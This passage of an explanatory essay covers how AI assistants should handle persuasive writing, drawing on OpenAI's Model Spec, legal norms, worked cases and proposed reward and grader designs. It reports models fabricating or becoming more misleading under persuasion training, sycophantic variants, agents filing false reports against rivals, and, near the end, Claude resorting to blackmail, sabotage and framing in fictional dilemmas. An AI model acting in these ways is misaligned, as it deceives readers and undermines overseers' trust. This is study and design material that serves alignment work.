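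Further training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the prompt increased it by as much as 27%. These gains are proportional, so if an ordinary conversation moved opinion by 8 points, a 51% gain would raise that to about 12. Both methods had larger effects than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person. They worked by getting the models to use more information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

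This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people, since a model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones and start adding inaccurate ones. But it fits Jones and colleagues' finding that, when GPT-4.5 argued with students, false answers were about as easy to argue for as true ones. If specific claims persuade readers whether or not they are true, training a model to persuade does little to make it check them.

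The same pressure exists in commercial copy. A manager who asks for a more convincing page will probably prefer the draft that includes "eleven hours a week". But political arguments differ from product pages, and these participants could reply to the model, whereas a clinic manager reading a web page cannot.

### Forecasts and briefs

There seems to be no published study of how often language models inflate forecasts in the business documents they draft. The shopping experiments are a poor substitute because a researcher can check an invented waterproof coating against a record. Before the results are in, a researcher assessing a founder's $19.2 million projection would have to judge whether it had a reasonable basis and whether the slide left out a fact like the customer's notice.

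The closest research is on how models read financial news. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) gave six small models fictional earnings announcements and made the commentary upbeat or gloomy independently of the results. In five of the six, the tone affected the forecast more than whether the company had beaten expectations, even though the tone carried no information. The models had at most 7.6 billion parameters, and some could barely tell which of two numbers was larger, so the finding may not apply to more capable models. If it does, investors who use a model to screen pitch decks will favor founders whose decks sound confident.

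Research on legal briefs has focused on fabrication. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries, and general-purpose models did so for at least 58%. Those tests used older systems, but the paper also describes an October 2026 case in which someone admitted filing legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

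*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examines whether models detect when a real case doesn't support the claim attached to it. Its opening example is a court filing that correctly cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* but quoted words that don't appear in the opinion. A fabricated quotation like this is harder to spot than an invented case, because a lawyer who only checks that the case exists will miss it.

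There also appear to be no published measurements of omitted adverse authority, which Rule 3.3 treats as a separate fault. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should compare each legal claim with the authority that a system offered, retrieved or omitted, but it is a position paper. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for assistance with briefs, covers summarising arguments, completing them and finding cases. It warns that models could encourage lawyers to write misleading briefs, but doesn't measure how often they do. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, but this wouldn't catch a case they left out.

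Omission is harder to test because the tester must first decide which adverse rulings the brief should have cited. The test would also need a record of the assistant's searches, because the finished brief looks the same whether the assistant never found a ruling or found it and left it out.

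## How an assistant should answer a request for persuasive writing

Language models often invent or omit facts when they write to sell, so developers have to decide what the models should do instead. OpenAI publishes its answer in the Model Spec, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave and guides their training.

### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

In the 27 October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) gave each one a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule. A user-level rule is a default that either the user or the developer of an application running on the model can switch off with an explicit instruction.

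OpenAI lets its models argue one side. In one of its examples, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and the model writes it without a rebuttal. In another, the model criticises OpenAI for keeping its models closed. In a third, it makes a case for Stalin as a leader while mentioning the millions of deaths his regime caused.

The main rule about deception is a user-level default. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, a model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", which include an investor reading a founder's deck. OpenAI defines a lie by omission more narrowly, as withholding information that would materially change the *user's* understanding of the truth. The founder who uploaded her customer's letter of notice already knows about it, so a slide that hides the letter from an investor wouldn't literally meet this definition.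 The general ban on misleading third parties probably still prohibits such a slide.

OpenAI illustrates the override with a developer who tells a chatbot named Fred not to admit that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred answers that it isn't sure. OpenAI approves, commenting that the model should comply "without trying to police the truth". Only an explicit instruction lifts the ban, and a marketing manager who asks for "an irresistible page" hasn't told the model to make things up. Although one sentence can switch the ban off, it would still prevent a good deal of fabrication if models followed it, since much of the fabrication that researchers have measured came from models that nobody had told to lie.

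OpenAI also lets a model invent official statistics for a satirical news article, such as an unemployment rate of 2.3%. It explains that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Satire is harmless because its readers also know that the numbers are jokes. For a persuasive document, the assistant should consider what the readers expect, not what the user expects. A manager who asks for an invented testimonial doesn't expect it to be true, but the clinic managers who read it will.

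A root-level rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. A model can write a speech for a candidate, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, even if the user explicitly asks for it. The rule covers only politics, although OpenAI's general principles also reject "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

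Another root-level rule, which users can't override, requires a model to refuse to help with illicit behaviour once the user reveals an illicit purpose. A founder who writes "Help me trick investors" is asking for help with fraud, so the model must refuse. If her purpose is unclear, the model should assume good intentions and comply. It shouldn't question her about her intentions to decide whether to refuse. Few founders describe what they are doing as fraud, so most misleading decks would fall under the weaker default.

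OpenAI's usage policies apply to its customers, not its models. According to the Spec, they prohibit scams, spam, political campaigning, lobbying and some forms of intentional deception. OpenAI can act against the account of a developer who breaks them. It enforces these policies mainly outside the model, because a violation often depends on what the customer does with the text.

That approach can catch someone who generates 1,200 handbag reviews a day, since the volume shows in the account's records. It is poorly suited to catching a single misleading deck, which looks like any other in those records. A model that has read the founder's folder is better placed to detect the problem.

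### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a manager writes "Since front desks lose eleven hours a week" and asks for a page based on that figure.

On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

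In OpenAI's revised Model Spec, the most important addition for persuasive writing is a rule about professional norms. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 compared the revision with the August version in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). It reports that GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model throughout, should follow the social and professional norms of the setting, because its work affects people who use or rely on the results as well as the user. For a pitch deck, those people include investors.

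OpenAI places this rule under care, not honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, while care includes attending to the people affected and doing work they can rely on. This division resembles the difference between lying to a user and helping the user mislead someone else. However, it doesn't settle whose norms apply. For example, a trial lawyer may leave out facts that a financial adviser would have to mention.

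Another new rule concerns confidential material. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. If she later asks for a message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. By the same reasoning, an assistant should raise the departing customer's letter with the founder rather than add it to the deck without her knowledge.

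OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from root level to user level. 日本時事新聞 explains that a side effect needs "explicit and specific" permission if it would harm other people more than social norms accept. This could affect an assistant that both writes the deck and emails it to investors.

Much of OpenAI's Model Spec stayed the same in the update. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a model can still take a side when someone asks and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and noted that users can still explicitly override user-level rules. 日本時事新聞 mentions no change to the default against misleading third parties, though a news article may not list every edit.

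Mowshowitz mainly criticised the new examples because many have "overdetermined answers", meaning that every consideration supports the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits this complaint, because leaving the news out protects the user and withholds nothing her colleagues are entitled to know. The customer's letter would make a harder example, because the founder shared it in confidence and the investor needs it. OpenAI's rules on confidentiality, professional norms and faithfulness to the user would then conflict, and the example would have to show which rule takes priority.

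### Three positions

People who agree that an assistant should help with persuasion can still disagree about what it owes the reader. Some think it should defer to the sender, others think it should act like a conscientious professional writer, and others would hold it to a stricter standard than any human writer.

One argument for deference is that a founder knows her business better than the assistant does and is legally responsible for the deck. Another is that an assistant that refused people it suspected would hurt many honest ones, even if its suspicions were fairly accurate. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 founders who ask for a growth slide are hiding something. An assistant that refused 18 of those 20, but also 5% of the honest founders, would turn away 49 honest people to stop 18 dishonest ones.

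Letting a model veto claims it finds doubtful also has a political drawback, because it gives the company that makes the model influence over what millions of people can argue. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants to avoid AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". A small clinic that can't afford a copywriter has good reason to want an assistant that writes what it asks for.

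Deferring to the sender harms readers most when the assistant has read the letter of notice. It makes no sense for figures the assistant invented, because the sender may mistake them for research.

The professional standard is attractive because readers already depend on it without noticing. Many of the decks and prospectuses they have learned to trust passed through writers, accountants and lawyers who had reputations or licences to lose, and who sometimes refused requests. If companies replace those people with software that writes whatever it is asked to, readers lose that check and go on trusting documents as before. OpenAI compares its model to a "conscientious employee" who pushes back politely and then respects the user's decision, but most professionals would refuse to carry out some decisions.

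This standard has the same faults as the professions it is based on. For example, some direct-mail writers have thought it normal to make a sales letter look like official post. An assistant may also have only ten minutes of conversation to go on, whereas a human writer may have worked with the client for years, so the assistant will sometimes question a sound claim. The founder then has to read and answer a note she didn't need.

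Those who want a stricter standard point to scale. A careless copywriter might invent a few statistics a month. If a model writes a million persuasive documents a day and invents a figure in 1% of them, readers receive 10,000 invented figures a day. Many of these may be similar because the same model wrote them, and a reader who sees similar figures on several websites may take that as confirmation. An assistant's inventions are also less excusable than a person's, since it can compare every number in a deck with the spreadsheet in seconds. It may also be unusually persuasive, as the e-book experiment suggested.

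But excessive caution spreads just as widely. If the model needlessly weakens or refuses 1% of those million documents, it lets down 10,000 people a day. Large companies can hire a copywriter instead, so this mostly hurts small ones. If every document has caveats, readers also learn to skip them, much as people seem to ignore the standard warning on mutual-fund advertisements. For a related reason, OpenAI tells its models not to avoid controversial topics in ways that, repeated at scale, could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

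All three positions permit a one-sided op-ed with accurate facts, and any sensible version of them forbids the assistant from presenting an invented statistic to its own user as real. They disagree about what to do when the user knows the truth and wants to keep it from the reader. A defender of deference would have the assistant follow an explicit instruction. A professional would refuse to write a sentence she knows will mislead someone who relies on it, whatever the client says. On the stricter view, the assistant should look for problems nobody has mentioned, and should sometimes refuse to write a document that would be acceptable from a human who wrote only one.

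The argument from scale is strongest for what the assistant adds by itself. A model can invent the same statistic in thousands of unrelated documents, so a developer has good reason to be stricter about this than an agency is with a junior copywriter. The argument is weaker for opinions, tone and the choice of which true points to emphasise, because these come from many senders who disagree with one another. Deferring to the sender is a sensible default for them. For material facts that the assistant has in front of it, the professional standard best protects readers without requiring the assistant to suspect every user.

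It also makes mistakes less harmful. Suppose the assistant writes the slide but asks all 67 founders in the earlier example (18 dishonest, 49 honest) whether a large customer is leaving. The honest founders lose a few seconds. Some dishonest founders will lie, but a founder who hadn't thought about the problem may change the slide.

### A procedure taken from the law

The legal tests for forecasts, puffery and advocacy differ, but judges keep returning to the same facts about the reader and the writer. An assistant can ask about them before it writes:

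1. **Who will read this?** Learned Hand excused a seller's boasts partly because the buyer was a business that could test the vacuum cleaner. A patient, a small donor or a first-time investor has less protection.
2. **What will the reader rely on?** Nobody chooses software because of the word "love", but a clinic may choose it because of "10 hours a week". A forecast also implies that the sender believes it and has reasons.
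3. **Who can check it?** In court, an opponent usually can. Most readers of decks and web pages have no such help, like a judge in an ex parte hearing.
4. **What does the assistant know?** This includes whatever a competent human writer would have noticed in the same files. It also includes the fact that a number came from nowhere.

The assistant should be most careful with a specific claim that matters to the decision, can't be checked by the reader, and conflicts with something in the folder. A boast that nobody relies on needs no note or footnote, even if the reader is a layman.

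The assistant should then write the strongest true case it can. This takes more skill than obeying or refusing, because it means searching the sender's material for good evidence she has overlooked. A confident draft that gets its facts right is at least as honest as a weak one full of qualifications, and the weak one may only lead the manager to use a tool that produces less accurate drafts.

If the document needs a fact the assistant doesn't have, the assistant should leave a marked gap, such as "average hours saved: figure and source needed", rather than make up a plausible number. OpenAI tells its models to omit an uncertain detail if it isn't essential, which is usually the best choice for statistics that would only be there to impress.

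An assistant should put its doubts in a separate note to the user, unless the document's reader needs them too. In an example from OpenAI, a user in a chat asks the model to add type labels to code that also seems to contain a bug. The model leaves the bug alone, since nobody asked for a repair, and mentions it below the code. An assistant working on a founder's pitch deck can do the same by writing, "The growth chart includes a customer who has given notice. An investor would probably want to know." A note that also listed eleven minor doubts would be worse, because the founder might miss the one that matters.

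The assistant should refuse only the false or misleading part of the request. OpenAI applies this approach when a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The model writes a lively advertisement without the exclusion and explains what it left out, because a user who doesn't know about a change can't object to it and may believe she has published something she hasn't.

This procedure works less well when nobody reads the note. A retailer might use a model to write 5,000 product descriptions that go straight to its website. In automated settings like this, OpenAI generally wants the model to return only the requested text, so the model can't add a note about doubtful claims. The assistant should leave out any claim the product data don't support. The retailer can also give it a separate field for reporting problems, as long as somebody checks that field before the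 page is published.

### Five requests

The table shows how an assistant might answer five requests under each position. The answers in the deference column apply when the user gives an explicit instruction and takes responsibility, though OpenAI's root-level ban on helping with illicit behaviour would rule some of them out.

| Request | Defer to the sender | Act as a professional would | Hold AI to a stricter standard |
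|---|---|---|---|
| A steep revenue forecast | Write it as the founder wants | Present it as a goal and show what it requires | Include only a forecast that the data support |
| A testimonial with no customer behind it | Write it | Refuse the quote and help obtain a real one | Refuse, and draft no quotes for customers to approve either |
| A fundraising letter with a misleading claim about matched gifts | Write it | Keep the emotion and correct the claim | Correct the claim, and refuse to tailor the letter to a donor's private grief |
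| A one-sided op-ed | Write it | Write it, with a note about disclosing the author's interest | Write it once, but not in dozens of versions for different signatories |
| A deck that must not mention the departing customer | Write it, including the 8% growth chart | Write it without figures that depend on that customer | Write nothing until the founder agrees to disclose the notice |

Suppose the founder uploads only her revenue spreadsheet and asks for a slide forecasting $19.2 million in 36 months. Six months of growth can't support that number, but the assistant can present it in a way that lets an investor assess it.

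If each clinic pays $500 a month, the company has 200 clinics today and would need about 3,200 to reach the target. It gained 74 in the past six months, or about 12 a month. It would have to gain an average of 83 a month, nearly seven times as many. At a steady 8% a month, it would gain about 237 in the last month alone.

The slide could read "Our goal: 3,200 clinics and $19.2 million in annual recurring revenue within three years", with the required pace shown underneath. The assistant should ask in its note what would make that pace possible. If the founder is close to a deal with an association of 4,000 dentists, for example, that deal deserves its own slide. If the spreadsheet shows that one account provides 30% of revenue, the assistant should also ask whether that customer is staying.

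The founder may insist on "We expect" instead of "Our goal". If she gives her reasons, the assistant can write the sentence and put the reasons beside it. If she replies that she doesn't really expect to get there, the sentence would be a lie, and the assistant should keep "Our goal". Someone who favours deference would write "We expect" in both cases and leave her to answer for it under the law on forecasts. Someone stricter might object even to stating the goal, because investors remember large numbers better than labels. But leaving it out would stop honest founders from telling investors how big the business could become, which investors in young companies often want to know.

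The testimonial is an easier case. The marketing manager asks for "a glowing quote from a dentist", but no dentist has said anything, so no rewording can make the quote true. A clinic manager who reads it will rely above all on the fact that a real customer had this experience, which she can't check. The assistant should refuse to write the quote as a customer's words and offer to draft an email asking for comments from the nine pilot clinics that saved time. If a designer only needs to see how the page will look, the assistant can fill the space with "Customer quote goes here", which nobody would publish as a genuine quote.

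The case is harder when the customer is real. Suppose Dr. Patel told the manager on the phone that the software had "saved our Mondays" and agreed to approve a short testimonial. A professional writer would draft one from the manager's notes and send it to Dr. Patel for changes. Busy customers do sign whatever someone sends them, which is a reason for the assistant to refuse. But refusing would also stop people from getting help with testimonials they mean. The assistant can reduce the risk by staying close to what Dr. Patel said and adding no hours, results or comparisons.

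The fundraising letter comes from a charity that runs a free dental van. Its director wants 20,000 past donors to cry and then give, and the assistant can help with both. The letter can open with a nine-year-old who missed a week of school with toothache, as long as she exists and her family has agreed. If the director has combined several children into one, the director should tell donors so in a short line, because they will picture a particular girl.

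Donors also rely on the letter for information about their money, and few will read the accounts. The director wants to write "$40 pays for a child's visit", but if the van costs $300,000 a year and provides 5,000 visits, the average visit costs $60. The letter would be no less moving if it said "$60 covers an average visit".

She also wants the line "Every dollar you give will be matched", because a foundation has promised up to $50,000. Suppose the foundation's letter in the folder shows that the foundation will pay the full amount whatever anyone else gives. The line would then mislead donors into believing that their gifts bring in extra money. The assistant should instead write, "A foundation has promised us $50,000. Help us raise the next $50,000." Someone who defers to the sender would keep the director's version, and donors would probably never find out.

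The strict and professional answers differ more over tailoring. A model could write 20,000 letters, each using something the charity knows about the recipient, such as a parent's recent death. A human fundraiser might mention the death in one sincere letter to an old friend of the charity, but the model's letters would reach thousands of people who don't know that a model picked out their vulnerability. OpenAI's root-level rule on targeted persuasion wouldn't apply, because the letters aren't political. The strict answer seems right here, and the charity loses little by it because it can still send the ordinary letter.

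In the op-ed, the founder wants to argue that her state should require publicly funded dental clinics to offer online booking. Readers of an opinion page expect one side, and opponents can reply, so the assistant doesn't need to add a paragraph about clinics that prefer the telephone. It might still answer that objection if that strengthens the argument. It should leave a marked gap for any statistic it can't support.

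Readers will also consider who is writing. If the byline calls her "a healthcare advocate", they won't know that she sells booking software, so the assistant should suggest adding her company and its business to the byline. It can also mention that a developer's usage policy may prohibit some customers from using AI for lobbying. On the stricter view, the number of copies matters. One op-ed under her own name contributes to a debate, but forty letters in different styles for forty supposed citizens would mislead editors about how many people care, so the assistant should refuse to write them, as a professional writer should.

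The deck is the most difficult case. The founder uploads her folder, including the letter of notice, and writes, "Don't mention the customer who's leaving." She may have an innocent reason. The contract might forbid her to name the customer, or the investor may already have the letter. Without interrogating her, the assistant can write the slides that don't depend on the letter, such as the product, team and pilot slides, and explain in a note that the growth slide would mislead an investor who doesn't know the customer is leaving.

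It can also offer a version that follows her instruction and describes revenue accurately. The slide would show "$840,000 in annual recurring revenue from continuing customers" and chart only those customers' growth. If the departing customer paid the same amount throughout, the chart would show revenue rising from $396,000 to $840,000 in six months, which looks better than the original. If the customer joined during that period, the chart would show much slower growth, and the founder can't honestly make that look faster.

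That slide removes the false impression about revenue, but it omits the reason a large customer left. If the reason was repeated outages, it would probably affect the investor's decision, and the founder should disclose it before taking the investor's money. The assistant should say so in its note to the founder. She could describe the loss without naming the customer: "One customer, with 30% of revenue, has given notice after service outages."

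Suppose she replies, "Use the 8% chart. They'll walk away if they find out." She has now made clear that she wants to hide the notice from the investor. Under OpenAI's user-level default alone, her explicit instruction might have been enough for the model to make the chart, but the ban on facilitating illicit behaviour should prevent that. An assistant that simply deferred to her would make the chart, perhaps after a warning. An assistant following the professional standard would refuse to make the chart or anything else meant to hide the notice, but would still help with an honest deck. One following the strict standard would stop all work on the fundraising until she agreed to disclose the notice. That protects the investor slightly better, but it ends the conversation in which she might have changed her mind.

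None of this permits the assistant to contact the investor. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality and tells them to treat a user's files as confidential by default. An assistant that has only drafted slides has given the investor no assurances to retract, unlike a lawyer who makes a noisy withdrawal. If it has been emailing investors and answering their questions for the company, it should stop sending the misleading figures and tell the founder why.

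## Training and testing the distinction

An assistant that leaves a gap for a missing figure, or asks whether a large customer is leaving, may please its user less than one that delivers a finished, impressive deck. Developers train models partly on what people like, so ordinary training could gradually remove these habits. A developer who wants to keep them needs a reward that takes the deck's readers into account, and a test that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

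### Why the user's rating is the wrong signal

Ratings work less well for persuasion documents than for recipes or spreadsheet formulas, because the person rating a persuasion document may gain from its faults, while someone who rates a recipe or formula also suffers if it is wrong. The founder rates the growth slide a minute after reading it. The investor who loses money because the slide left out the letter never gets to rate it, and the training run may be long over by the time she learns about the customer.

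Sales figures have the same defect, because they show that a clinic bought the software but not what it believed at the time. Some models became more misleading in the experiments that trained them on simulated buyers' choices or on evaluators' ratings.

Approval is a doubtful guide even when the user is the only reader, as Naveed and Fain found in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement but stay respectful, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and the fourth had no added instructions. All four scored 53–54% on a general-knowledge test. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no added instructions, 44.7% for the mildly agreeable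 one and 8.7% for the strongly agreeable one.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of the four versions and rated it on a five-point scale. The accurate version, which had stood up best to pressure, averaged 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The strongly agreeable version averaged 4.47 for respect, and the ordinary version averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. A developer who chose between the versions by these ratings would reject the accurate one.

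Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the policy questions had no right answer, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked its bluntness more than its disagreement. If so, an assistant might avoid most of the disapproval by raising its doubts politely.

In a second study, 198 people used the model's feedback to revise two complaint emails, including one to a shop that had sent cheaper headphones than the ones ordered. The emails were meant to persuade, but a language model graded them, so the results don't show what a shop would have believed.

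A separate test, closer to the founder's situation, measured how feedback changed when a user said "I really like" a piece of work. The ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 65.2% for the accurate version. A founder who says she loves her growth chart may therefore hear less about its flaws.

A developer could try to include the other side's view by training on complaints from readers and competitors, but competitors can file false complaints. In Ye and Steinhardt's *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), marketing agents on a simulated social network competed for votes and could report one another for deceptive posts. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither related to marketing. These agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. When every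 report led to removal, the network lost well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

The researchers got better results from mechanisms that tracked each agent's reliability and punished repeated false reports more heavily. A rival scheduling company would have the same motive to complain about a truthful product page, so a developer would have to check complaints before training on them.

### Requests that differ in one fact

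One way to teach the distinction is to write pairs of requests that differ in only one fact. For example, in both requests, the founder uploads her folder and writes, "Give me a confident growth slide." In one, the largest customer has just renewed, and the right draft is the 8% chart. In the other, the folder contains the letter of notice, and the right draft charts the continuing customers and comes with a note to the founder. The two drafts should sound equally confident, or the model may learn to write timidly whenever it finds bad news.

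The fact can sit in the evidence, the reader's knowledge or the setting:

| Document | Fact that differs | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slide | Whether the investor has already received the letter | Whether the slide has to account for it |
| Product page | Whether the pilot measured hours or only asked if clinics saved time | Whether the page can give a number |
| Fundraising letter | Whether the foundation's money depends on other gifts | Whether the letter can promise a match |
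| Request for a court order | Whether the other side will be heard | Whether the lawyer must include adverse facts |
| Growth slide | Whether the renewal letter came by post or email | Nothing |

The last row is as important as the others, because without pairs like it a model could learn that any difference in the folder calls for a caveat. The developer should also vary where the decisive fact appears, putting it in a letter, a row of a billing spreadsheet or a remark the founder makes in passing. A model that has only seen the fact in a file called "Notice of termination" may learn to react to the file name.

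The model should get credit only when it handles both halves of a pair correctly. A model that always draws the 8% chart without reading the folder would get half the drafts in the renewal pairs right, which might look like partial success, but it would get none of the pairs right. A model that added a warning about customers to every deck would also fail every pair.

Researchers already use paired examples to test for flattery. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories, with each pair describing the same personal conflict from opposite sides. The strongly agreeable version of the model told both narrators that they were in the right in 62.7% of the pairs, compared with 24.6% for the ordinary version. That test checks whether the model's judgment stays the same when the narrator changes, whereas a test of persuasive writing would check whether the draft changes when the facts change. Training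 on pairs with different facts is a proposal, and its results are uncertain. It would also be expensive, since someone with good judgment has to decide what the right draft is for both sets of facts in each pair.

### A grader that checks the claims

Training on thousands of drafts requires an automatic grader. A grader that gives the whole draft one mark for honesty might miss an invented number in an otherwise careful page. A better grader would split the draft into separate claims, classify each one, and apply the test that suits its type. The table applies this method to five lines from a product page.

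| Claim | Kind | What the grader checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scheduling your team will love" | Puffery | Whether anything nearby gives it a factual meaning | Passes |
| "Front desks lose eleven hours a week to scheduling" | Fact | Whether the user's files contain a source | Unsupported |
| "In our pilot, nine of twelve clinics saved staff time" | Fact | Whether it matches the pilot results | Supported |
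| "We think our calendar is the easiest to learn" | Opinion | Whether the files suggest that the company thinks otherwise, or has never seen a rival's calendar | Needs a question to the manager |
| "Our next release will halve your phone calls" | Forecast | Whether the files give a reasonable basis | Unsupported |

"Supported" means only that the claim matches what the user supplied. If the founder's spreadsheet is wrong, the grader will pass a false number. That is the right result for training, because the assistant couldn't have known the number was false, but the investor still receives it.

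Splitting a draft into claims won't reveal what it leaves out, so the grader also has to list the facts in the folder that a reasonable reader would want to know, then check whether the draft is misleading without them. This is harder than checking the claims, because a folder may contain hundreds of facts that the draft rightly omits.

True claims can also add up to a false message, as they did in Papa John's advertisements. To catch this, the developer could show the finished draft to a second model that hasn't seen the folder and ask it whether any large customer is leaving, or how many clinics took part in the study. If the model answers "probably not" to the first question and the folder contains the letter, the slide has misled it. A model is an imperfect substitute for an investor, so people would need to answer the same questions for a sample of drafts. They may find that easier than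 labelling sentences as paltering or empty rhetoric, a task on which the labellers in Liang and colleagues' study barely agreed.

Ye and Steinhardt have tried one part of this, separating puffery from deception. They had GPT-5.4 judge the transcripts of 896 marketing agents against a long set of written criteria. Under these criteria, "best on the market", "you'll love it" and "game-changer" counted as conventional hype rather than deception. A product claim counted as deceptive only if it was concrete, material, and either clearly false or part of a plan to deceive. One example was an advertisement claiming that a charger for a single device worked with every device ever made. The researchers refined the criteria by reading the results themselves.

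They used these judgments to check a cheaper judge, GPT-5-mini, which had labelled the agents in the main experiments using a much shorter prompt that didn't mention puffery. The two judges gave the same label to 88.8% of the agents. GPT-5-mini flagged 275 agents as violators, and GPT-5.4 also flagged 258 of them (93.8%). But GPT-5-mini missed 83 of the 341 agents that GPT-5.4 flagged, so it found only 75.7% of them.

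A judge that never flagged anyone would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about 62% of the time, so the 88.8% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. The two models being compared also come from the same company, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice.

The criteria would need changes before a developer could use them on decks and product pages. The claim "Front desks lose eleven hours a week" would probably pass because it isn't clearly false, although nobody has evidence for it. Hiding a crucial limitation counts as deception only if the agent's written reasoning shows that it planned to, so a model that draws the 8% chart without mentioning the letter in its reasoning would probably pass too. A better grader would apply the substantiation rule from advertising law and treat a factual claim as a fault unless the files support it.

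### What a fabrication should cost

The developer then has to combine the grader's findings with a measure of how persuasive the draft is. The formula and numbers here are an illustration, not a tested recipe. Let *P* be the draft's persuasiveness, measured as the share of test readers who choose it over a standard draft. The reward is

R = P − aU − bM − cH

where *U* is the number of unsupported claims, *M* the number of material omissions and *H* the number of needless caveats. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the penalty for each.

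Suppose an honest product page scores 0.60 for persuasiveness, and the same page with the fabricated claim "Clinically proven to save 10 hours a week" scores 0.72. The fabrication adds 0.12, so if the grader catches every fabrication, the penalty *a* must exceed 0.12 for the honest page to score higher. If the grader catches only 40%, the average penalty is 0.4*a*, so *a* must exceed 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30.

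Alternatively, the grader can give a zero to any draft in which it detects a fabrication, however persuasive the draft is. If it detects 40% of fabrications, the fabricated page still scores 0.72 in the other 60% of cases and averages 0.43, well below the honest page's 0.60.

| Fabrications caught | Penalty must exceed | Fabricated page's average under a fixed bar | Does the bar favour the honest page? |
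|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 0 | Yes |
| 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.65 | No |

With these numbers, the bar works as long as the grader catches more than one fabrication in six. The developer also doesn't have to guess how much each fabrication gains. A penalty of 0.30 would deter this fabrication, but one that gained 0.35 would still produce a net gain even if the grader caught it every time.

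The bar, which gives a draft zero if any claim is flagged, is harsh when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 3% of true claims. A page with eight true claims would pass only 78% of the time, so its average score would fall from 0.60 to 0.47. A vaguer page with three true claims and a persuasiveness of 0.55 would pass 91% of the time and average 0.50. Training would favour the vaguer page, and clinic managers would get less information. A large penalty per flagged claim creates the same pressure. The developer can reduce this pressure by having a second grader, or a person, check each flag before the draft scores zero.

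Penalties for omissions are harder to set. Suppose that disclosing the customer's notice lowers the deck's persuasiveness from 0.60 to 0.35. The penalty for omitting it would have to exceed 0.25 if the grader caught every omission, or about 0.63 if it caught 40%. Hiding a fact adds more to a draft's persuasiveness the more that fact matters to the reader's decision, so a flat penalty would deter minor omissions but not the worst ones. It would be better to compare each draft's persuasiveness only with that of drafts disclosing the same material facts. The model would then learn to present the customer's departure well, and omitting it would not increase the model's reward.

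The grader should also penalise needless caveats. Readers seem to ignore stock warnings, so adding "Results may vary" might help a draft pass the grader while leaving it almost as persuasive. The grader should count a caveat as needless only if it gives the reader no reason to change her estimate.

A sensible reward would probably use both methods. A fixed bar suits factual claims that can be checked against the user's files, where the grader should make few mistakes. Adjustable penalties suit matters of degree, such as whether a page needs one caveat or two.

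### Training on cases or on reasons

A developer could train the model simply to imitate good drafts, or could also include the reasons for each choice. Anthropic's researchers compared these approaches on a different problem, in which models facing fictional dilemmas resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used responses in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with datasets of equal size and got similar results.

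A third kind of data was even more efficient. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, matching the effect of 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

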